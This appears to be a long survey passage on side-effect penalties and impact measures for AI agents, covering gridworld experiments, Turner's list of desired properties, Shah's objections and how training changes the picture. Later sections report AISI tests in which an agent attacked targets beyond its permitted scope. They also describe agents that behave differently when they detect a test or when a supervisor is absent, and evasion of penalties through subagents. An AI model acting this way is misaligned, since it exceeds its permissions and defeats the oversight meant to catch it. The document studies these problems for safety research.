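In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used worlds like these to find out which part of a penalty causes which fault. They combined the three baselines with eight deviation measures, which were versions of unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility that differed in whether delay mattered and whether gains counted as well as losses. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They rescaled the hidden score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the fault the world was built to expose.

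| World | Score with no penalty | Which penalties failed | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting-state baseline | Taking the diner's food |
| Vase | 0.98 | Nearly all measures that penalise taking the vase off the belt, with the inaction baseline | Putting the vase back to break |
| Box | 0 | Unreachability, with every baseline | Pushing the box into the corner |

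Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. The version of relative reachability that counted only irreversible losses also passed with the inaction baseline, because it gave the agent nothing to offset.

An agent without a penalty already behaves well most of the time in the Sushi and Vase worlds, so these worlds can show that a penalty makes an agent worse but can hardly show that it helps. Only the Box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage. Averaging the three scores would hide this difference between the worlds. The agent with no penalty would get 0.59 and relative reachability with the starting-state baseline would get about 0.67, although the first fails by jamming the box and the second by taking the sushi.

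For each penalty and world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A score of 0 is strong evidence against a penalty, because none of the eight weights did better. A score of 1 shows that a good weight exists, but this is weaker evidence for the penalty, because the designer of a real agent has no hidden score to find that weight with. Leike and colleagues had warned that an agent trained using the hidden score would not count as progress, and using that score to choose among eight weights is a mild case of this.

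Turner and colleagues introduced a fourth world in *Conservative Agency*, where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches the goal. With the inaction baseline, the losses-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, and the versions that penalised any change left it alone. This supports the argument for penalising gains in ability. But the result didn't carry over to the off-switch world in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interrupted agent gets stuck on its square and the episode continues. So the result can depend on how a programmer represents being switched off.

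The Sushi, Vase and Box worlds also contain no chance events, so they are a limited test of the measures in the second section. If every plan has one certain outcome, the expected difference equals the expected distance, and penalties built on them would lead to identical behaviour. The variance of the outcome would be zero for every fixed plan, so a variance penalty would fail the Box test at any weight. A measure under which Gamble is acceptable could still pass all three tests. Detecting that fault requires a test with a chance event like the coin toss and a hidden score in which gains in some episodes can't cancel losses in others.

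Krakovna and colleagues also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. A household robot would lack such a model, so the tests leave out any errors it would make in predicting this baseline.

### Testing the future-tasks method

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-tasks method with two simpler agents. One had no extra reward, and the other earned a reward for remaining able to return to its starting state. They made taking the sushi slightly slower than leaving it, so that an ordinary agent would never take it, and they put the vase on the shortest path to the goal instead of on a belt. They also added a harder world based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has to collect two or three coins, with an equal number of boxes in the way, and it can save time by pushing boxes into places they can't be moved back from. The coins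 vanish when the agent takes them, so even a careful agent can't restore the starting state.

The table gives the average number of faults per episode. In the "exact" rows, the agent kept a separate estimate for every state and goal. In the "learned" rows, a small neural network estimated the values. The reference agent is the imaginary second agent that starts each future task from the baseline state.

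| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box jammed | Jammed boxes, two-coin world | Jammed boxes, three-coin world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
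| Future tasks, with reference agent, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Two cells are blank because the exact method ran out of memory in the three-coin world.

Krakovna and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward separately and confirmed that all the exact agents had reached it. Any fault in those rows is therefore due to the reward itself. Rewarding the ability to return to the start works for the vase but fails when the task requires something irreversible, as expected from the omelette example. Adding the reference agent removes the interference with the sushi and changes nothing else.

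In the learned rows, the network's approximation prevented about three quarters of the jams with two boxes and about two thirds with three, while the exact method prevented all of them. Two worlds are too few to show a trend, and the learned agents also trained for fewer episodes and discounted the future more heavily. The shortfall still matters because approximation is the only option in larger worlds.

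Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight better than in 2018. They used the largest weight that still let the agent collect its full task reward, or at least 90 percent of it for the learned agents. This rule doesn't use the hidden score, so a designer could follow it with a real agent.

#### Predicting interference before training

A short calculation predicts the fault in the Sushi world without any training. Suppose the world is in state A and will change permanently to state B unless the agent prevents it. Let F(A) and F(B) be the probabilities that the future task is to reach A or B. If the agent holds the world in A, the future task is worth

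F(A) + γF(B)

on average, because A is already there and B is one step away. If the agent lets the change happen, the future task is worth only F(B), because A is now out of reach. The agent therefore gains by interfering whenever

F(A) > (1 − γ) · F(B)

The exact agents used γ = 0.99. At that value, an agent benefits from interfering unless B is at least 100 times as likely as A to be the goal. The method gives all goals the same probability, so the agent interferes.

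Adding a reference agent that starts in B removes the incentive to hold the world in A. The reference agent can never reach A, so a task with that goal is worth nothing to the real agent either. Holding the world in A is then worth γF(B), which is less than F(B). A designer can do this check by hand, and it complements training runs by showing how much the result depends on the choice of future tasks.

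None of the five worlds includes damage that the agent causes after a delay, so the results don't settle the argument about the front door on a windy day, where the inaction and stepwise baselines lead to different actions.

### Moving to larger worlds

Exact relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states. A house with 20 objects, each either intact or broken, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* makes this criticism. Krakovna and colleagues concede in their 2018 paper that the exact method isn't practical beyond grid worlds, and suggest using a sample of representative states instead.

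Preserving only the agent's ability to return to the starting state would take much less computation. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* includes a proof that this limits how much the agent can lose on the goal its designers really wanted, because the agent can always go back and then do whatever it could have done at the start. If it is certain to get back in three steps, no reward is negative, and γ = 0.9, its prospects are at least 0.9³, or 73 percent, of what they were at the start. But the guarantee doesn't help in worlds that don't allow a return, such as the Box and Sokoban worlds.

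Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli instead tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using their single learned utility. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and an agent can easily disturb them. The levels are large and randomly generated, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one layout. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, which suggests that the method needs neither a long list of utilities nor hand-picked ones. It is less clear that one learned utility would protect what people care about in a house or a city, because those things have much less in common than patterns of cells do.

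Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, changed *when* impact counts. They studied penalties based on the distance between states, and proved that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. We can see how such a total arises by penalising each step for the change in distance, where d₀ is the distance from the baseline at the start and d₁, d₂ and so on are the later distances:

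(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1}) = d_T − d₀

The intermediate distances all cancel. Suppose a robot either lifts a vase off a table, cleans underneath and puts it back, or breaks the vase on the first step and leaves it broken. Let the distance be 1 whenever the vase is out of place or broken.

| What happens | Distance at each step | Penalty for the distance at every step | Penalty for changes in distance |
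|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lifts the vase and puts it back | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Robot breaks the vase, short episode | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot breaks the vase, episode of 100 steps | 0, then 1 for 100 steps | 100 | 1 |

In a short episode with a penalty at every step, the total penalty for briefly lifting the vase is almost as large as for breaking it, and the total for the same broken vase is 25 times as large if the episode is longer. Penalizing changes instead avoids both problems, so one penalty weight can suit episodes of different lengths.

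In grid worlds, Griffin and colleagues found that their penalties prevented side effects and still let the agents finish their tasks. The penalties also work with learning algorithms that have no model of the world. But a penalty on the final state doesn't count temporary harm. A robot could lock the owner out all afternoon and avoid the penalty by opening the door just before the episode ends. It could also leave a vase on a moving conveyor belt without penalty, as long as the vase is still intact when the episode ends.

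### Counting forbidden actions by language-model agents

Agents built on language models now browse the web, edit code and operate other people's software, so their side effects no longer occur only in games. Tests of these agents usually check whether the agent did something its instructions ruled out, rather than measure how far it moved the world from a baseline.

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from simulated cybersecurity tasks it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. Each task had a defined scope and a set of rules. Astra completed an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off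 the classifiers that normally block this activity, so these rates don't apply to the product customers use.

The rates count *completed* attacks, so they reflect both a model's inclination to attack and its skill. A weaker model that tried as often but usually failed would look better behaved. AISI also reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Deciding what counts as unsanctioned can also be difficult. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

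The same tests can also look quite different depending on whether one counts actions, counts runs or calculates a rate for each model. In another set of cybersecurity runs, AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent. Of those actions, 17 came from one model, Mythos 5, which took part in 43 of the runs. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35.

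OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. In tests of web browsing and office work, it was also less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. These are the developer's own findings, but they don't contradict AISI's, because OpenAI averaged over many ordinary tasks while AISI looked at one kind of situation in which a model might go wrong. An agent can become safer on typical tasks while becoming more dangerous in unusual situations. Choosing a penalty weight for good average behaviour could also produce this combination.

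#### What an impact measure would add

AISI's counts compare an agent's actions with a list of what it may do. OpenAI's flags are a little closer to an impact measure because they take severity into account, but a flag is still a judgment about behaviour rather than a comparison with a world where the agent did nothing.

The two approaches can rank the same runs in opposite order. Suppose a coding agent is told to fix a program and to work in only one folder. In one run, it opens a harmless file in another folder and changes nothing. In a second run, it stays in its own folder but deletes 1,000 customer records stored there. A count of rule violations gives 1 for the first run and 0 for the second, while a count of altered records gives 0 and 1,000.

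The second count is easier in software than in a house. A tester can copy the whole computer, let the agent work on one copy while the other sits idle for the same time, and compare the two. Changes from clocks and routine backups appear in both copies, so they mostly cancel. The comparison would still have the dust problem from the fifth section, since reformatting a long file changes thousands of characters and may harm nobody, while changing one digit in a bank account number can be disastrous. It also misses effects outside the computer, which include most of the effects of any email the agent sends.

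Rules can also forbid an agent to read a password file. Reading one gives the agent new power without changing anything the comparison would show, like quietly taking the detonator in the previous section. A measure of attainable utility could register this, but someone would have to estimate what the agent could achieve with each password. Overman and Bayati's overseer scores may be more practical because they don't require that estimate.

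### Agents that recognise a test

Help Net Security reports that AISI considers *simulation awareness* the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have detected signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result.

Leike and colleagues had built a small version of this problem in 2017. In their absent-supervisor world, an agent that takes a shortcut to the goal loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away, so a researcher who looked only at the supervised episodes would not have seen the problem.

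An agent with an impact penalty could look less safe in a test than it is if it believes it is in a simulation. It may expect to have little impact there, as in the previous section, and so act more freely than it would outside. Awareness of a test can also make an agent look safer than it is, so a tester should find out what the agent believes about its surroundings before deciding which way to correct the result.

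Newer models may be harder to test. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding that two later models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If that awareness improves behaviour during tests, scores could stay the same while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and to warn that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

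Arithmetic supports this warning even for an agent that doesn't suspect it is being tested. If an agent does serious damage in one task out of 1,000, a test of 100 tasks will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A test of 54,000 tasks should turn up about 54 cases, but only if the tasks include the situations that lead to the damage. Leike and colleagues observed that tests can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one. They wanted researchers to combine testing with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and with formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement.

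## Judging a proposed measure: wanted properties and their conflicts

Tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so researchers have also tried to say in advance what properties a good impact measure would have. In 2018, Turner listed 16 that he wanted from a measure before anybody relied on it to restrain an arbitrarily powerful agent.

| Group | Property | What the measure must do |
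|---|---|---|
| Independence | Any goal | Work with every task, and trade impact off against the task smoothly |
| | No human values | Need no complicated facts about what people want |
| | Any representation | Give about the same score if we describe the same world in other terms |
| | Any environment | Work in every world that a computer could simulate |
| Concept | Natural kind | Rest on one simple, sharply defined idea |
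| | Apparent rationality | Need no special-purpose hacks |
| Size | Scope | Give larger changes higher scores |
| | Irreversibility | Give changes that are harder to undo higher scores |
| Human control | Corrigibility | Never make an agent harder to correct |
| | Shutdown safety | Penalise plans that would do great damage if the agent stopped halfway |
| | Known limit | Let designers work out the largest possible impact before they start the agent |
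| Incentives | No offsetting | Give no reason to push the world back towards the baseline |
| | No clinginess or scapegoating | Give no reason to stop other people's effects, or to get other people to do the damage |
| | Dynamic consistency | Give no reason to get round the measure later, or to build a successor with a high impact |
| | Robustness | Catch every large effect, without designers having to list every loophole |
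| Practicality | Efficiency | Allow a calculation, or a good approximation, at reasonable cost |

Turner wanted an impact measure to be independent of human values because it is a safeguard for cases where the goal is wrong. If the goal and the measure rely on the same learned model of human values, an error in that model can spoil both. He also argued that a reliable measure of *bad* change would be as hard to build as a correct goal, since an agent could simply minimise that measure.

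Shutdown safety can make an agent reject a plan that would almost always go well. Suppose the cleaning robot has a plan called *Lawn*, in which it carries all the furniture outside, cleans the empty rooms and brings everything back, for a task utility of 10 and contents worth 10. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that somebody switches the robot off while the furniture is outside, in which case rain ruins all of it. The expected distance of the contents' value from 10 is then only 0.1. But a shutdown-safe measure has to consider what would happen if the robot stopped after each action, and the penalties for carrying the furniture out then add up to 10. With a weight of 1, Lawn scores at most 0, so the robot prefers Careful, which scores 7.

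Turner saw this in one of his grid worlds. The agent waited until its plan was nearly over to step into a dog's path, because stopping there earlier would have meant running over the dog.

Offsetting is also hard to define. An agent can do it in advance, for example by building a machine that, at the push of a button, rescues the vase from the conveyor belt, earns the reward and then puts the vase back. But if designers penalise each movement of every machine an agent builds, the agent can't build a self-driving car to take somebody to work. Turner suggested forbidding any action that doesn't make the task easier to achieve than doing nothing would. This rules out putting the vase back as a separate step, but not if the agent treats building and running the machine as one large action.

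Turner gave AUP a tick for all 16 properties, where a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". One tick rested on the claim that creating a high-impact successor would score about as high as being one. Armstrong later showed that an agent could get round the penalty by creating a subagent, so some of the ticks meant only that nobody had found a counterexample yet. Turner has since added a note to the list that he no longer endorses grading measures this way.

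### A useless measure that meets nearly the whole list

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, found a more basic gap. Suppose that u lies between 0 and 1 and is always 0 when the agent does nothing, and that the penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for everything else. Doing nothing then scores 0 and every other action scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent never acts.

This penalty doesn't depend on the goal, on human values or on how we describe the world, and it takes no effort to calculate. The agent has nothing to offset and no reason to build a successor. The penalty doesn't grow with the size of a change, but Shah counted the two size properties as satisfied because the agent never changes anything. A designer who disagrees can add any ordinary measure to the penalty of 2. The table shows this sum for the house, with task utility and the expected distance from 10 both divided by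 10.

| Plan | Task utility | Score with a penalty of 2 | Score with a penalty of 2 plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Fast | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Gamble | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The last column ranks Careful above Fast and Gamble, as we would want, but the robot still waits.

Shah conceded that a flat penalty fails one property on the list, since it doesn't seem to be a natural kind. Turner replied that the list therefore already excluded it. Shah answered that "anything other than inaction has an impact" is a fairly natural idea, and that naturalness is a matter of taste, unlike the penalty's uselessness. In a comment under Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which introduced AUP, Shah made the same point with a constant penalty of 1.01 and asked for usefulness to be a separate property. Turner said he was thinking of adding one.

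The constant penalty isn't even safe when doing nothing causes harm, as with the self-driving car in the fourth section. A list of wanted properties that includes usefulness therefore also needs a safe default.

Shah proposed that the measure alone should rule out every extinction scenario and still let AI do most of what we use it for today. He doubted that AUP would meet this standard. In a comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he imagined that people were used to the small reference action that defines the impact unit, but that any other action made them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Suppose every auxiliary utility is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it doesn't, and the reference action changes each utility by 0.001. An action that raises the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point changes each utility by 0.01, or ten impact units. If the designer allows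 five units, the penalty is 2, and the agent can never take that action.

Turner saw this sensitivity as an advantage, because an agent that avoids changing its chance of being switched off will also avoid doing things people disapprove of. Shah replied that disapproval gives the agent only limited guidance, because it wouldn't lead the agent to stop an asteroid, even if the agent knew that people wanted it to.

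Shah also objected to a rule in AUP meant to stop the agent from inflating the impact unit. The rule gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expected to increase the unit, and Shah guessed that this would rule out about half of all actions. Turner called this a great point, but added that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in *some* low-impact way.

### Values, safety and usefulness

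Shah claims more broadly that no impact measure can be free of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. He uses the board game Go as an example. AI programs now beat the best human players, and hardly anybody considers this a disaster. But people might have cared enormously about never losing to a machine, and then the same physical events would have been a disaster. A measure that ignores values would give those events the same score in both cases.

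We can turn the example into a short proof:

1. A measure that is free of human values gives a plan the same score whatever people care about.
2. For any useful plan, we can imagine people with values that make this plan a catastrophe.
3. If the measure permits the plan, it fails to protect those people. If it forbids the plan, it takes something useful away from us.

So no value-free measure can be both safe and useful for every set of values that people might have had, but one might still work for the values people actually have. Perhaps nearly all the things we would call catastrophes share some physical feature, such as an agent gaining far more power than ordinary tasks require. A measure of that feature would work for us even if it were defined without reference to our values, though it would not work for people who cared only about Go.

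The claim about actual people is therefore a conjecture, and Shah said he had neither proved it nor given an argument strong enough that everyone should believe it. Turner asked for a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. He also warned that it is easy to confuse "nobody can do this" with "I don't see how to do this". Shah then settled on the more modest position that anyone who proposes a measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

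Krakovna would give up part of the first property. She thinks it matters little whether a measure is completely free of values, as long as it is easier to design than a full account of what people value. This avoids the conflict, but it weakens Turner's protection against shared errors, because a mistake about values could again affect both the goal and the measure. Lindner and colleagues also concluded that current measures need some notion of value, but still considered the approach promising.

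Several designs from 2025 and 2026 get their value judgments from people in some form. Nayebi's agent waits for human approval, Overman and Bayati use scores from overseers, and Heitzig and Potham measure what people can achieve, with a formula that favours the weakest.

### Doubts about the whole approach

In 2019 Turner asked on LessWrong why many researchers expected so little from impact measures. Oliver Habryka had recommended a grant for Turner's work, but had also written that he and others he had talked to thought the work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment.

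Christiano's doubt was about gradual loss of control. He expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complex, until people depended on AI for everything and no longer chose their own direction. This could take months or years, and competition would keep anyone from pausing for long. Suppose that each week people hand over 1 percent of the decisions they still make, each time to a different AI. After five years they make only about 7 percent of their original decisions, though no single AI has taken over more than 1 percent.

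Turner replied that limits on each agent would at least slow this down, and that nobody would be surprised by a sudden jump in one agent's abilities. He wanted a measure under which a group's total impact never exceeds the sum of its members' budgets. But in the pond example, all the fish died even though each robot's measured impact on them was zero, so measures that compare one agent with its own inaction don't have this property. Even under a measure that did, 1,000 agents could use 1,000 budgets. Christiano accepted that low impact would help if people could build AI that transforms the world, had agreed not to, and mainly feared doing so by accident, but he thought this situation unlikely.

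Competition also discourages developers from using a strict impact penalty. Turner himself listed the drawbacks of a penalty, including extra computation, extra design work and the time lost in starting with a strict weight and relaxing it slowly. One developer who sets the weight too low, or drops the penalty, could undo everyone else's restraint. If ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of doing this in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Turner hoped that low-impact AI could answer technical questions and so help people solve the rest of the alignment problem. That might shorten the period of risk, but developers would still have an incentive to weaken or drop the penalty in the meantime.

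Wei Dai, another participant, thought that AUP aimed only to prevent catastrophes and would allow smaller harms. On his view, people could reasonably use it to reduce the risk of a global disaster, which might justify accepting those harms, but not to invent a better widget.

#### Why penalise a goal that could be correct?

If the goal is right, a penalty can't improve the agent's choice and can make it worse. With the goal u + √(10v) from the third section, the robot already prefers Careful, which scores 17.5. Adding a penalty for v's expected distance from 10 doesn't improve this choice, and if the penalty's weight is above about 7.5, the robot stops cleaning.

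Designers rarely know that a goal is right. Lindner and colleagues divide a reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. Designers are much more likely to get the second part wrong, because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part. Lindner and colleagues quote Turner and colleagues' suggestion that the penalty's weight reflects how wrong the designer thinks the stated reward may be, which would mean the weight should fall as confidence in the goal rises.

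Participants in the 2019 discussion raised two further difficulties. First, a slightly wrong penalty can make a goal worse. The variance penalty in the second section did this by giving the robot a new reason to lock the family out. Second, a participant called Vaniver pointed out that even a perfect measure of impact can't make up for a goal that greatly overrates something. If the goal gives Fast a utility of 100, a penalty of 10 won't stop the robot from choosing it. A bounded goal can rule out disasters, as the first section explained, but the agent may still choose badly among plans with smaller penalties.

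### Different uses for a measure

Some of these disagreements arise because people expect different things from an impact measure. A later LessWrong post separated four uses.

| Use | How it would work | Doubt that affects it most |
|---|---|---|
| Caution while learning values | The penalty shrinks as the AI gathers evidence about what people want | The AI may become confident too early |
| Safety during training and testing | The penalty limits what a half-trained system tries to do, and designers remove it later | The system may not have learned to follow the penalty |
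| Limiting a finished AI | The AI answers questions or does one task without wider influence | Competitors may use AI without limits |
| Clearer concepts | Researchers learn what "impact" and "power" mean, even if no AI ever uses the measure | The concepts may not turn out to be useful |

For the first use, the post describes an AI that starts with laundry and dishes, and moves on to tasks like running a company only after it has learned a lot about human culture. The objection that a correct goal needs no penalty is weak here, because the penalty is meant to disappear as the goal improves.

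Turner came to value the last use most. In a later comment he agreed that no one had a good account of how impact measures would work for very advanced AI, or how to get every developer to adopt them. He kept working on them because they had led to unexpected results, including mathematical results about why agents with very different goals would seek power.

### What changes for agents produced by training

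Turner now says, in a second warning at the start of his 2018 proposal, that he wrote it as though a reward function specifies what an agent wants, which he considers a serious misconception about how training works. He now thinks a reward mostly determines how strongly training reinforces whatever the agent just did.

A standard learning rule shows what he means. In its simplest form, after the agent takes action a in state s, training changes the network's parameters θ by

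Δθ = α · (u − μR) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes this action more likely in this state. The penalised reward appears only as a multiplier. In the house, with a weight of 1 and the expected distance as R, the multiplier is 7 for Careful and 0 for Fast. Without the penalty, it would be 8 for Careful and 10 for Fast. The penalty therefore makes training favour careful cleaning, but the finished robot need not calculate R or care about it.

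This affects the guarantees in earlier sections. Turner proved that an AUP agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty is above 1, but the proof assumes a planner that searches for the plan with the highest penalised score, U. A trained network may instead have learned habits that kept impact low in its training houses but fail in a different kind of house. Good results in grid worlds are still evidence that penalties can train careful behaviour, but they don't show that the agent would refuse a drastic plan it had never encountered.

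Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). He argued that adding a penalty to the training objective does little if the danger is that the trained model has goals that differ from that objective. The penalty might happen to make a safe model the easiest one for training to find, but he thought it would be hard to know whether it had. He thought it would help if designers could inspect the model's internal workings and verify that it keeps its impact low, though he expected more from verifying that it accepts correction.

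Hubinger proposed using the mathematics of AUP to check something else, whether a method of optimisation serves some values better than others. Suppose we give the same method to several different goals, and record how much better each one does than if its agent had done nothing. AUP averages the sizes of such changes. Hubinger takes their standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

non-neutrality = SD(Vᵢ(policy found for goal i) − Vᵢ(doing nothing)), taken over the goals i

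If three goals gain 0.3 each, the average gain is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0. If they gain 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is about 0.24. This unevenness relates to Christiano's worry about gradual loss of control. AI might be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, such as profit, than other things people care about. The easy goals would then slowly become dominant, even if every AI did what its users asked.

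A reader pointed out that no method can help with some goals, such as building a perpetual motion machine, so including them makes every useful method look biased. Rescaling the goals might fix this, but the reader wasn't sure how. Another reader worried that a deceptive model could behave neutrally only while somebody was measuring it. Hubinger replied that the measure should apply to the algorithm inside the model, not to its outputs, but agreed that a model planning beyond the current test could still cheat. The measure also needs a set of goals that covers everything people value, which brings back the problem of choosing auxiliary utilities.
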